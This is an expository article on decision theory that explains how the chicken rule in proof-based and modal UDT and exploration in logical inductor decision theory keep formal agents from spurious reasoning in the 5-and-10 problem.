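# Diagonalisation against one's own action: the chicken rule in modal decision theory and exploration in logical inductor decision theory

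## What goes wrong when an agent reasons about actions it will not take?

In decision theory, a diagonal rule makes an agent take an action if the agent becomes sure that it will not take that action. For example, a program that must pick up either a five or a ten banknote might start with a rule to pick up the five if it can prove that it will leave the five. The program can never correctly prove in advance that it will leave the five, because finding the proof would make it pick up the five.

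Since 2011 researchers have built rules like this into two kinds of formal model. In proof-based decision theory, where an agent acts on what it can prove about its own behaviour, the rule is called the chicken rule. In models that use logical inductors (algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted), it appears as exploration: the agent takes every action with some small probability, including the ones it expects to reject. Without some such rule, an agent that knows itself well can choose the worse of two options even though its logic is flawless. This is why researchers make the agent willing to act against its own forecast, even at a loss.

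### An agent inside its own problem

A textbook decision-maker has a function from actions to outcomes. It evaluates the function for each action and picks the action with the best outcome. This works for a video game player, who is outside the game and can press any button. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) considers the harder case of an agent that is part of the world it is trying to influence.

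Suppose the agent and the world that contains it are both deterministic programs, and the agent has the source code of both. (Quining, a standard programming trick, lets a program refer to its own code.) The agent will take exactly one action. It is a mathematical fact that the agent takes none of the others, yet it has to compare them with the one it does take. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask how to construct the situation in which a deterministic part of the world does something that it doesn't do.

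The usual test case is the 5-and-10 problem. The agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its utility is the amount it takes, so it should take the $10 bill. A denotes the action that the agent's program returns, and U denotes the utility. The world program returns 5 if A = 5 and 10 if A = 10.

A natural design has the agent search for proofs of statements such as "if A = 5 then U = 5", one for each action, and then take the action with the highest proven value of U. Vladimir Slepnev proposed such agents as a formal model of updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's idea that an agent should pick the overall policy with the best expected result.

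In formal logic, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. If the agent is going to take the five, then "if A = 10 then U = 10" and "if A = 10 then U = 0" are both true. Slepnev (2011) gives another example in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, where it is true that if the agent takes a different action, Santa appears. He adds that such conditionals are also provable when the world is computable. Anyone who has proved that the agent will not take the ten can prove in one more line that taking it pays nothing.

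The literature calls this a spurious proof, meaning a valid proof that an action has a bad result, which holds only because the agent does not take the action. Such a proof would be harmless if the agent found it only after deciding, but it can also be the reason the agent rejects the action.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. It proves, for example, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that there is no largest prime. It can also describe computer programs, because running a program is a calculation, so "A = 5" counts as a sentence of arithmetic.

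Coding proofs as numbers lets PA express facts about its own proofs. We write □φ for the sentence "PA proves φ". For example, □(2 + 2 = 4) is the true statement that PA proves 2 + 2 = 4. If ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent.

The diagonal lemma supplies sentences that refer to themselves. For any property F that PA can express, there is a sentence ψ for which PA proves "ψ if and only if F holds of ψ". If F is the property of being unprovable in PA, the lemma yields Gödel's sentence, which is true if and only if PA does not prove it.

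By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable then φ"), then PA proves φ. An essay in Inference recounts that Löb found the theorem to answer a question from the logician Leon Henkin about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability. H is built so that PA proves □H → H, so by the theorem PA proves H. The theorem also implies that PA proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ, which is surprising because every instance of □φ → φ is true if PA's axioms are sound.

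To prove the theorem, suppose PA proves □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. If PA proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, because any proof in PA can be verified in PA, and φ follows from ψ and □ψ. This argument can itself be formalised in PA, so PA proves □ψ → □φ. Combined with □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. PA therefore proves ψ, so it also proves □ψ and φ.

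### How the agent proves its way to the five

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives the cleanest version of the argument. Its agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device it uses to learn whether PA proves a given sentence. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible utilities and records the first u for which PA proves "if I take this action then U = u". It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. Suppose the list for taking the five begins with 5, and the list for taking the ten begins with 0.

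1. PA proves "if A = 5 then U = 5" straight from the code of the world. As 5 heads the list for that action, the agent records 5 for the five. PA can prove that it does so.
2. Now suppose, inside PA, that A = 5 is provable.
3. Then A ≠ 10 is provable, since the agent takes only one bill.
4. Then "if A = 10 then U = 0" is provable, because its antecedent is provably false.
5. As 0 heads the list for the ten, the agent records 0 for the ten and never gets as far as asking about 10.
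6. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the five. PA has now proved that if A = 5 is provable, then A = 5.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A = 5. PA is sound, so the agent takes the five.

The argument supposes that A = 5 is provable only to derive a conditional, so it does not assume its own conclusion. PA proves, without that supposition, that if A = 5 is provable then A = 5, because the agent's code makes it take that action if such a proof exists. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves A = 5.

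PA proves both "if A = 10 then U = 0" and "if A = 10 then U = 10". The two statements are consistent, since together they imply only that A is not 10, and PA has proved nothing false. The agent goes wrong because it accepts the first proof it finds for each action. If it tried U = 10 first when evaluating the ten, it would record 10 and take the ten, whatever else PA proves.

Benson-Tilsen marks the steps in the derivation that depend on this. They go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds that proof", and they require the agent to know a good deal about the order of its own search. If those steps always worked, the mirror-image argument would also prove A = 10, and PA would contradict itself. He then shows that the agent's choice depends only on the true utilities and the first number on each list. For the two bills, with ties going to the ten, his theorem implies that the agent takes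 the five exactly when the first number it tries for the ten is below both 5 and the first number it tries for the five. If both lists begin with 0, the agent correctly takes the ten, but it bases that choice on a spurious value of 0 that it recorded for the five.

The problem is not limited to one odd design. Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which has no lists, spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y" in which x is larger than y. If it finds one, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten by default. Let φ be that sentence with x = 5 and y = 0. A proof of φ would make the agent take the five, and taking the five makes both halves of φ true, so φ is provable by Löb's theorem. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that this agent always takes the five if it has enough time to search. The same argument does not prove the mirror-image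 sentence, because finding a proof never makes this agent take the ten.

An agent could instead search for proofs in favour of either bill, from shortest to longest, and act on the first it finds. This works when the world program is two lines long, because the genuine proofs are very short. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, explains why it does not work in general. If the branch of the world program that returns 10 contains a long, complicated computation, a genuine proof that the ten is best must follow that computation to its end. The spurious proof for the five can ignore that branch and stays about as long as before, so the agent finds it first and takes the five.

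In Slepnev's main example in the same post, a separate program gives the agent a proof, and the agent acts on it only after checking that it is valid and that it shows one action to be the best available. The program searches for a proof that the inferior action is best, and by Löb's theorem it finds a valid one, so the agent takes the inferior action despite checking the proof.

The problem arises when an agent compares actions. Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, contrasts Slepnev's agent with one that acts as soon as it has proved that some action reaches a fixed goal. That agent is safe from spurious proofs because it relies on a single conditional, whose antecedent is true because it is about the action the agent does take. However, it settles for "good enough". An agent that abandons a fallback option only for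 something provably better is again vulnerable to spurious proofs, because it must also prove a conditional about the fallback.

In a world this simple, the agent could ignore itself and read from the world program what *any* program would earn by returning 10. Benson-Tilsen grants that this would give the correct values. But researchers want agents that can also handle worlds containing copies or predictions of them, where nobody has marked the places at which the agent's choice enters. Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who states a decision problem with a blank for the agent has already separated the agent from the world, and that this separation is most of the task. They take the 5-and-10 problem as evidence that nobody quite understands what it means to weigh an option, even when everything is known and the agent need only pick the larger sum. They are not predicting that intelligent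 machines will be troubled by knowing their own actions.

### The same gap in probabilities

An agent that works with probabilities runs into the difficulty in another form. The usual way to evaluate an action a is to condition on it:

P(U = u | a) = P(U = u and a) / P(a)

A Bayesian reasoner in the standard theory is logically omniscient, meaning that it gives probability 1 to every logical truth. If it knows its own code, and the code returns 5, then it gives A = 10 probability 0. Proof search gave too many values for taking the ten, but when this reasoner conditions on A = 10, the probability of any utility is 0/0, which is undefined.

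The possibility of hardware failure, which people often raise in reply, keeps the probability of each action above zero, but it doesn't make the agent's estimate of an action's value sensible. *Embedded Agency* and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* both illustrate this with a cosmic ray. Suppose the agent takes the five unless a ray damages its circuits, in which case it takes the ten. P(A = 10) is then tiny but positive, so the expected utility given the ten is defined, but it only reflects cases where the agent is damaged. If the agent counts the damage as a loss of $50, that expected utility is 10 − 50 = −40, and it stays with the five. If this calculation is also why the agent takes the five whenever it is undamaged, its reasoning is badly wrong, and experience won't correct it because the agent hardly ever takes the ten.

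The figure of −40 is a conditional expectation, the utility the agent correctly expects after adding "I take the ten" to its beliefs. A counterfactual expectation is the utility the agent would get if it took the ten with the ray no more likely than before, which is very nearly 10. Evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses actions by their conditional expectations, while causal decision theory (CDT) uses counterfactual ones. The usual method for CDT comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, and involves drawing the graph of causes, cutting the arrows that lead into the action, setting the action by hand and working out what follows.

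CDT chooses correctly between the two bills once somebody has drawn the causal graph. Soares and Fallenstein object that the graph must represent the agent's action as a single node, while an accurate description of the world represents the agent as many transistors. They say nobody knows how to extract such a graph from such a description in general. If the agent can also prove that it will take the five, then supposing that it takes the ten contradicts mathematics as well as physics. Demski and Garrabrant note that most existing accounts of counterfactuals do not cover logically impossible cases.

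### What it means to diagonalise

One way to avoid the problem is to keep the theory of counterfactuals unchanged but prevent the agent from ever being certain that it will not take an action. This technique is an old one in logic. Alan Turing imagined a program that correctly predicts whether any given program will ever halt. From it he built a second program that gets the prediction about itself and then does the opposite. Any prediction about the second program is therefore wrong, so no such predictor can exist.

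An agent diagonalises against a prediction when it acts so as to make the prediction false. A diagonal rule makes the agent do this to its own conclusions about what it will not do. Under the chicken rule, the conclusion is a proof that the agent will not take an action, and under exploration in agents that use logical inductors, it is a probability very close to zero that the agent will take it.

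## How does a proof-searching agent come to take an action it has proved it will not take?

An agent whose proof system proves only true things never takes an action it has proved it will not take. Under the chicken rule, the agent would take the action if it found such a proof, which would make the proof's conclusion false, so no such proof exists. Vladimir Nesov, who developed proof-based decision theory with Slepnev, worked out the rule in April 2011. In a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, he recalled his original wording as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Later that year Slepnev posted a thought experiment about an agent with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gives a much cleaner result there.

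### The agent of 2011

Slepnev's agent knows its own source code and that of the world program. With PA as its proof system, it works as follows.

1. If PA proves "A ≠ a" for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a utility u for which PA proves "if A = a then U = u". If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule. Slepnev called it playing chicken with the universe, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

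In the first two steps, the agent must determine whether a proof exists among infinitely many candidates. An ordinary program could search forever without learning that there is none, so the agent uses a halting oracle. An earlier version searched for proofs up to a fixed length. Slepnev disliked this limit because it was an arbitrary constant that nobody could derive from the world program. Removing the limit was no better, since an agent that stops at the first proof it finds may stop at a spurious one.

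Slepnev tried the new agent on Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000. A second box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The agent can take the second box alone (A = 1) or both boxes (A = 2). In his version the prediction is perfect because the world program runs the agent's code to fill the boxes, then runs it again to determine what the agent takes. PA can therefore prove, from the world program alone, that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000.

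The agent will take one box as long as PA proves no other values. Suppose PA also proved "if A = 1 then U = 42". The utility can't be both 42 and 1,000,000, so PA would prove A ≠ 1. Step 1 would then make the agent return 1, so PA would have proved something false.

The same argument works for any problem. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, step 1 returns such an action, so PA has a false theorem. If PA is sound, step 1 therefore never returns an action, and the agent always goes on to step 2. There it finds at most one utility for each action, because proofs of two different utilities for the same action would together prove that the agent does not take it.

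Slepnev first wrote that PA would be *inconsistent* if the rule fired, then changed this to *unsound* after a reader objected. A theory can prove falsehoods without contradicting itself. But PA can prove facts about the agent's code, so the rule firing can still imply inconsistency. Suppose step 1 checks action 1 before action 2. If PA proves A ≠ 1, it can also prove that this proof exists and that the code therefore returns 1, so PA contradicts itself. If PA instead proves A ≠ 2, it can also prove that the agent returns something at step 1, which must be 1 because A ≠ 2. The code returns 1 at that step only if PA proves A ≠ 1, and PA can prove that this would make PA inconsistent. PA therefore proves its own inconsistency, which a consistent theory can do but a sound one can't.

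### How the rule stops a spurious proof

In the 5-and-10 problem, the argument that leads the agent to take the five includes a proof that A ≠ 10. With the chicken rule, such a proof makes the agent take the ten, at least if step 1 checks the ten first. PA then proves "if A = 5 is provable, then A = 10", which doesn't help derive A = 5 by Löb's theorem.

Step 1 prevents PA from proving what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, a proof that the agent takes one box would also prove that it does not take both, which would trigger step 1. The argument above does prove that the agent takes one box, but it assumes that PA is sound, which PA cannot prove. In Slepnev's description, the world is as deterministic as before, but the oracle puts this determinism just beyond what the formal system can prove.

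It follows that PA remains consistent when "A = a" is added as an axiom, for any action a. One commenter on the post at first saw this as a general way to build counterfactual worlds, as consistent theories of what each action would lead to. The commenter soon became less impressed, because replacing the agent with an equivalent program that PA cannot analyse would have much the same effect. That replacement requires finding every copy of the agent in the world, and anyone who can do that has already solved the problem the theory was meant to solve.

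Another reader asked whether the agent could instead recognise and ignore empty conditionals, counting "if P then Q" as empty if its shortest proof refutes P or proves Q outright. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by tampering with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on the order in which the system lists its proofs, which nobody knew how to reason about. The chicken rule makes such a test unnecessary because it prevents refutations of the agent's actions from existing.

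The chicken rule does not help an agent that finds too few proofs. If PA cannot prove what some action leads to, the agent gives up at step 2. Slepnev noted that this often happens in games between players who are not in symmetrical positions, and he did not claim to have a good answer for them.

### A search order that does the same work

The agents that Benson-Tilsen studied have no chicken rule, and the first number they try for each action can lead them to choose a suboptimal action. He therefore asked which search orders guarantee the best result when the designer knows the possible actions and utilities but not which action leads to which utility.

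His answer is to start each action's list with a value at least as high as every possible utility. Suppose each list starts with ∞, a symbol treated as larger than any number. If PA proved that the agent will not take action a, it would also prove "if A = a then U = ∞", because a false antecedent implies anything. The agent would record ∞ for a, and then take some action with ∞ recorded for it. PA would then have proved that an action the agent takes yields utility ∞, which is false. If PA is sound, there is no such proof, and the agent records only true values. If there is a highest possible utility, each list can start with that instead.

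No other choice of first numbers is safe. If some possible utility is higher than the lowest first number, another action might yield that utility. The agent would then never take the action with the lowest first number, even if that action would yield a thousand times as much. Benson-Tilsen concludes that, for this class of agents, playing chicken is the only way to be sure of winning.

He complains, though, that an agent following the rule seems to be deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge. He also doubts that an agent able to rewrite its own code would choose to keep the rule (that is, he doubts the rule is reflectively consistent). His theorem rules out every other search order for these agents, which makes the first complaint harder to act on. But the theorem covers a narrow class of agents, and he calls the result only "some small evidence" that agents who know all the logical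 consequences of their beliefs may have to cripple their self-knowledge.

### Modal UDT

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) presents an algorithm with no separate chicken step. The algorithm starts with a list of actions and a list of outcomes ordered from best to worst.

1. Take the best outcome. For each action in order, ask whether PA proves "if I take this action, this outcome follows". Take the first action for which the answer is yes.
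2. If no action passes, do the same with the next-best outcome, and so on down the list.
3. If the search reaches the end without finding a proof, take a default action.

This is modal UDT, which Slepnev had formulated in the modal logic of provability. In his description, the agent first collects every provable statement of the form "this action leads to this outcome", then takes the action paired with the best outcome. The two descriptions lead to the same choice if they break ties the same way. Like the 2011 agent, modal UDT needs a halting oracle. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they intend the algorithm as a definition of choosing the best action, not as a program to run.

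Modal UDT follows the chicken rule implicitly. If PA proves that the agent will not take action a, it also proves, vacuously, that a leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent checks the best outcome first, so it will take a unless it has already found another action that provably leads to that outcome. For the agents that fell for spurious proofs, such a proof could instead make a look worthless.

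Soares and Fallenstein use this to show that the algorithm works. Suppose PA proves that the agent will not take action a. If the agent took a, PA would have proved a falsehood, so the agent must take some other action that PA has proved to lead to the best outcome. If PA is sound, that outcome follows. If PA refutes none of the actions, every proof the agent finds is genuine. In both cases, the agent gets the best outcome that PA can prove it able to get.

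One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents. An agent gets 3 if it defects while the other cooperates, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 if it cooperates while the other defects. Because both agents run the same program, PA proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. Modal UDT first looks for a proof that either action yields 3 and finds none. It then looks for a proof that an action yields 2, finds one for cooperating, and cooperates.

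The agent first searches for a proof that some action yields 3, though neither action can. PA proves that cooperating yields 2, so it could prove "if I cooperate, I get 3" only by proving that the agent will not cooperate. The same goes for defecting. In this first pass, the agent therefore checks for each action whether PA proves that the agent will not take it, and takes it if so. This is the explicit chicken rule, step 1 of Slepnev's agent. Modal UDT starts by applying this rule whenever PA can prove that the top outcome is unattainable.

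The protection depends on the agent reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein ask what happens if someone uses the algorithm to advise a different program, one that always returns Low. The available actions are High, Med and Low, with outcomes 3, 2 and 1. PA can easily prove that this program never returns Med, so it also proves that returning Med leads to 3. If the algorithm considers Med before High, it wrongly recommends Med. The mistake goes uncorrected because the recommendation doesn't affect what the other program does. When modal UDT evaluates its own actions, taking the recommended action would contradict what was proved.

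### The five and the ten in both orders

Modal UDT solves the 5-and-10 problem whichever bill it considers first, but the order affects what PA can prove about the agent. *From halting oracles to modal logic*, a tutorial on translating programs with oracles into modal formulas, gives a method for calculating what PA can prove. The method is to read off the agent's code a formula that describes when it takes an action, and then solve that formula as an equation.

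The equations belong to Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL), which treats sentences such as "A = 10" as single letters and has rules for reasoning about □. The agent can only check what is provable about its own action, so the action appears on the right-hand side of its equation only inside a □. By a theorem about GL, every such equation has a solution, called a fixed point, in which the action no longer appears on the right, and any two solutions are provably equivalent.

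Suppose that the outcomes are 10 and 5, and that the agent considers the five first. It asks whether PA proves "if A = 5 then U = 10". The world program pays 5 for the five, so PA can prove this only by proving that the agent will not take the five. If there is such a proof, the agent takes the five. Otherwise it asks whether PA proves "if A = 10 then U = 10". PA does, so the agent takes the ten. The agent's behaviour therefore satisfies

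A = 5 ↔ □¬(A = 5).

The agent takes the five if and only if PA proves that it will not. This behaviour comes entirely from the order of the search rather than from a rule written into the agent.

To solve the equation, suppose that □¬(A = 5) holds. Since PA can verify its own proofs, it also proves □¬(A = 5), and from this and the equation it proves A = 5. PA then proves both A = 5 and its negation, so □⊥ holds. In the other direction, if PA is inconsistent it proves everything, including ¬(A = 5). So □¬(A = 5) is equivalent to □⊥, and the solution is

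A = 5 ↔ □⊥.

The agent takes the five if and only if PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so the agent takes the ten. But PA cannot prove this, because "A = 10" is now equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof of that statement in PA. If PA proved it, PA would prove □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it would prove ⊥.

The tutorial's notation gives a check on this result. Let a stand for "A = 10" and u for "U = 10". The code of the agent gives a ↔ ¬□(¬a → u) ∧ □(a → u), and the code of the world gives u ↔ a. Replacing u by a turns the first □ into □(¬a → a), which is the same as □a, and the second into □(a → a), which is always true. What remains is

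a ↔ ¬□a.

This is the equation for Gödel's sentence, and its solution is ¬□⊥, which agrees with the result above. If an agent considers the five first, it takes the ten, and "A = 10" is a true sentence that PA can't prove.

In the tutorial's own example, the agent considers the better action first. It checks whether PA proves "if A = 10 then U = 10", finds that PA does, and takes the ten. The equation is a ↔ □(a → u). Since u is equivalent to a here, this becomes a ↔ □(a → a), so a is true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves A = 10.

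It follows that PA also proves A ≠ 5, and therefore the absurd statement "if A = 5 then U = 10". This does no harm, because the agent already has the best outcome and never considers the five. With this order, a proof that the agent won't take the five doesn't make it take the five. Slepnev's agent of 2011 can't have this self-knowledge in either order, since any proof of A = 10 would also be a proof of A ≠ 5 and would trigger its step 1. Benson-Tilsen's complaint about sabotaged self-knowledge therefore has less force against modal UDT, which can sometimes prove what it will do and still do the right thing.

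### How well modal UDT performs

The calculation for two banknotes is a special case of a general theorem. *Third-person counterfactuals*, a research post on how to evaluate such agents, traces the first version to a two-day visit by Kenny Easwaran, during which he and his hosts unexpectedly found a proof. The theorem covers problems that are fair in a precise sense: the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes, and not on how it came to choose it. Any two agents that take the same action must get the same outcome. If a and b describe the actions of two agents, and P gives the outcome of an action, the condition is

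(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

It isn't enough for the condition to be true. GL must also prove it, and the theorem calls such a problem provably extensional.

For every provably extensional problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT, when it searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom, gets the best outcome any agent could get. The statement φ can list the outcome each action really leads to. The proof then takes two steps.

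1. Let a* be an action with the best achievable outcome, o*. By φ, an agent that takes a* gets o*, and by fairness this applies to modal UDT too. The extended system therefore proves "if I take a*, then o* follows", and the search ends there at the latest.
2. Suppose the search ends earlier, with a proof that some action b leads to an outcome o. The agent takes b, and since the extended system is sound, it really gets o. The search runs from best to worst, so o is at least as good as o*. No action does better than o*, so o and o* are equally good.

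The second step uses the implicit chicken rule. If the agent proved vacuously that b leads to some impossibly good outcome, it would take b, and the system would have proved something false.

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that the agent doesn't need a table of outcomes made for each problem. This matters because giving the agent such a table as an axiom may look like cheating. The agent can instead use a strong enough statement of consistency, such as that PA is consistent, or that PA remains consistent when this is added as an axiom, and so on. For any given problem, some statement in this sequence is strong enough. Fallenstein also checked that the theorem should hold both for the version that searches from best to worst and for a version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken step. For this result, then, it makes no difference whether the designer writes down the chicken rule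 or leaves it to the search order.

In the theorem, the choice of axiom can depend on the problem. No single version of modal UDT is best on every fair problem, because for any decision theory T, one can construct a problem that computes what T would do in it, gives the second-best outcome to any agent that does the same, and gives the best outcome to every other agent. The problem is fair because two agents that act alike get the same outcome. T gets the second-best outcome, while a very simple agent that takes another action gets the best. A version of modal UDT with stronger axioms can also get the best outcome, because it is a different agent from T and can prove what T does.

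Fairness excludes many problems that decision theorists care about. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the second box if and only if it finds a proof in PA that the agent will take that box alone. The outcome then depends on what is provable about the agent as well as on what the agent does. Researchers wrote a program to calculate modal UDT's choice in this problem, and found that the agent takes whatever action its designer happened to choose as the default. This result led them to find an error in their earlier whiteboard proof, which had given a different answer. Soares and Fallenstein add that the algorithm has trouble whenever PA is too weak to prove what an action leads to, which may well happen if other agents are searching for proofs about what it will do. It also has trouble with worlds that involve chance.

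The theorem compares modal UDT with other agents that take other actions. *Third-person counterfactuals* instead compares what the agent gets with what the same agent would have got by acting differently. There, an action leads to an outcome if PA proves that the outcome follows from the action and does not prove that the agent won't take the action. The second condition excludes implications that hold only because the agent doesn't take the action. If every action leads to exactly one outcome in this sense, modal UDT takes the one with the best outcome. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent gets the best outcome on the list, as Soares and Fallenstein's argument showed. In the remaining cases, PA rules out no action but can't determine the outcome of at least one, and the definition assigns no outcome to that action.

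The post calls this optimality result rather trivial because the result evaluates the agent by much the same standard that the agent uses to choose. The result therefore can't reveal a mistake in the standard, and in some problems the standard assigns a bad outcome to a safe action.

### Whether anyone still needs the explicit rule

After moving the agent into modal logic, Slepnev noticed that the chicken rule had disappeared, and said he could no longer remember why they had needed it. One reply was that the 2011 model looked for only one utility for each action. An agent that stops at the first value it can prove needs a guarantee that it couldn't also prove a second, and the chicken rule provides one. Modal UDT doesn't need this guarantee. If PA proves several outcomes for an action, the agent uses the best of them, so a vacuous proof that the action leads to something terrible can't deter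 it. The person who replied had first heard from Will Sawin that an agent could play chicken implicitly.

The optimality theorem confirms Slepnev's claim for modal UDT. But the claim relies on the fact that, in that setting, a refuted action implies every outcome and the agent has a list of outcomes with the best at the top. He later said that modal UDT is as far as this line of work goes. It handles a single agent in a world that someone has written as a modal formula, whereas the real world is more like a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to local rules.

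Another reply to Slepnev concerned evidential agents. When such an agent can prove it will not take an action, probabilities conditional on that action are 0/0. Modal UDT can derive the best outcome from a refuted action, but an evidential agent cannot assign any value to such an action, whatever the order of its search. It needs the explicit chicken rule to prevent refutations, so that every conditional probability it uses is defined.

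Benson-Tilsen had already noticed that the rule does not carry over easily to probabilities. The obvious probabilistic version is to take any action immediately if it has probability 0. He warned that in a framework by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which assigns probabilities to logical sentences, including sentences about those probabilities, this rule might raise an unwanted action's probability only to an infinitesimal, which is above zero but smaller than every positive real number. He saw such difficulties as one reason to develop a theory of logical uncertainty, which would describe how to reason without already knowing everything that follows from one's beliefs.

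## Why must an agent that learns from a logical inductor sometimes do what it expects not to do?

A logical inductor estimates an action's value through bets on what will happen if the agent takes it. If the agent does not take the action, the market refunds those bets. No trader therefore loses money on a wrong estimate of an action the agent never takes, and the estimate may last forever. If the agent sometimes takes actions it expects to reject, wrong bets about them lose money, and the agent learns what the actions are worth.

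### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a theory of logical uncertainty of the kind Benson-Tilsen had wanted. Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π should give a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7. The logically omniscient reasoner of standard probability theory can't give that answer, because it already knows the digit.

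The new theory treats probabilities as prices. A share of a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If P_n(φ) = 0.3, anyone can buy or sell a share of φ for 30 cents on day n. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem that PA can prove in at most n characters.

The participants are programs called traders. On each day n, a trader reads the prices so far, including that day's, and orders purchases and sales. It must compute its orders in time polynomial in n. The orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

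A plausible world is an assignment of true and false to sentences that fits the theorems published so far, and a trader's holdings have a value in each such world. A trader exploits the market if its losses in plausible worlds never exceed some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the deductive process publishes the sentence, every share is worth $1, and each further purchase earns the trader 50 cents. Its losses could never have exceeded what it paid before the sentence was published, so it exploits the market.

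A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. Many kinds of good reasoning follow from this condition. If a fast program can list a sequence of theorems, the inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, even if the proofs are far too long to have appeared by then. If nobody can efficiently predict certain digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10%.

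These guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a logical inductor would still be one if every price on day 23 were set to zero. More than one sequence of prices can also satisfy the condition, so two logical inductors can disagree for a long time.

The paper also shows how to compute such a market, using three programs.

- The Budgeter takes a trader with a given budget and scales down any order that could lose more than the trader has left.
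- The Trading Firm combines all the efficiently computable traders into one, with less weight on those further down its list.
- The Market Maker finds prices at which the firm's combined orders can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true.

The firm's total gains therefore stay below $1. If any trader on its list could exploit the market, the firm would exploit it too, so none of them can. The proof works for any order of the list, so a trader that makes foolish bets can come first and start with a large share of the money.

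### Bets that the market refunds

The inductor's probability of φ given ψ is the usual ratio, P(φ and ψ) / P(ψ). In a market, this ratio is the price of a bet on φ that counts only if ψ is true.

Traders can build such a bet from ordinary shares. Suppose "A = 10" costs 20 cents and "A = 10 and U = 1" costs 5 cents, so the conditional price is 5/20, or 25 cents. A trader buys one share of "A = 10 and U = 1" and pays for it by selling a quarter of a share of "A = 10". There are three possible results.

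- The agent takes the ten and U = 1. The trader receives $1 and owes 25 cents, so it gains 75 cents.
- The agent takes the ten and U is not 1. The trader receives nothing and owes 25 cents.
- The agent doesn't take the ten. Both shares are worthless, and the trader neither gains nor loses.

This package is a conditional contract. It works like a 25-cent bet on U = 1, except that the market refunds the 25 cents if the agent does not take the ten.

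For a quantity U between 0 and 1, the inductor's expectation is an average of the prices of sentences such as "U is above 0.3". Conditional prices give conditional expectations in the same way. Under logical inductor decision theory (LIDT), an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it.

If the price of ψ is exactly zero, Garrabrant and colleagues set the conditional probability to 1, and suggest justifying this by the principle that anything follows from a contradiction. An action with a price of zero would then have the highest possible expected utility, much as modal UDT can prove that an action leads to the best outcome once it has proved that it won't take that action. But this convention doesn't help if the price is one in a million, because the ratio is then defined and traders can push it anywhere.

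### The agent that never learns about the ten

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, applied LIDT to the 5-and-10 problem. He considered a series of agents, one for each day, that all face the same choice. The agent on day n uses that day's prices and follows this rule:

A_n = 5 if E(U_n | A_n = 5) > E(U_n | A_n = 10), and A_n = 10 otherwise.

Its utility is U_n = A_n / 10, so the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. Garrabrant argued that for some logical inductors the agents take the five forever, instead of taking the ten from some day onwards as one would hope.

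His inductor resembles the one in the original paper, except that a single trader starts with most of the money. Each day this trader spends all its money on conditional contracts, as follows.

1. It bets that U is 0.5 if the agent takes the five, and that U is close to 0 if the agent takes the ten. Nobody else has enough money to move these expectations much.
2. The agent compares 0.5 with roughly 0 and takes the five.
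3. The trader's bets about the five were accurate, so it loses nothing on them.
4. The market refunds its bets about the ten.
5. The next day the trader has as much money as before and does the same again.

Other traders may value the ten correctly, but they can't profit from it. They can buy contracts on "U = 1 if A = 10" for almost nothing, but the market refunds them every day. Since no trader makes unlimited profits, the market is still a logical inductor, even though its estimate for the ten is wrong every day.

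The trader can reuse its money only once the deductive process has established what the agent did. Garrabrant therefore assumes this happens by the next day. He notes that if it takes longer, the trader can use the same strategy on days spaced further apart.

The false estimate makes the agent leave the ten, so the agent never gets evidence against the estimate. Garrabrant considers this the same phenomenon as the spurious proofs of proof-based agents. In his example, the agent has the wrong belief because one rich trader paid for it, whereas in the proof-based case a valid proof supplied the bad value.

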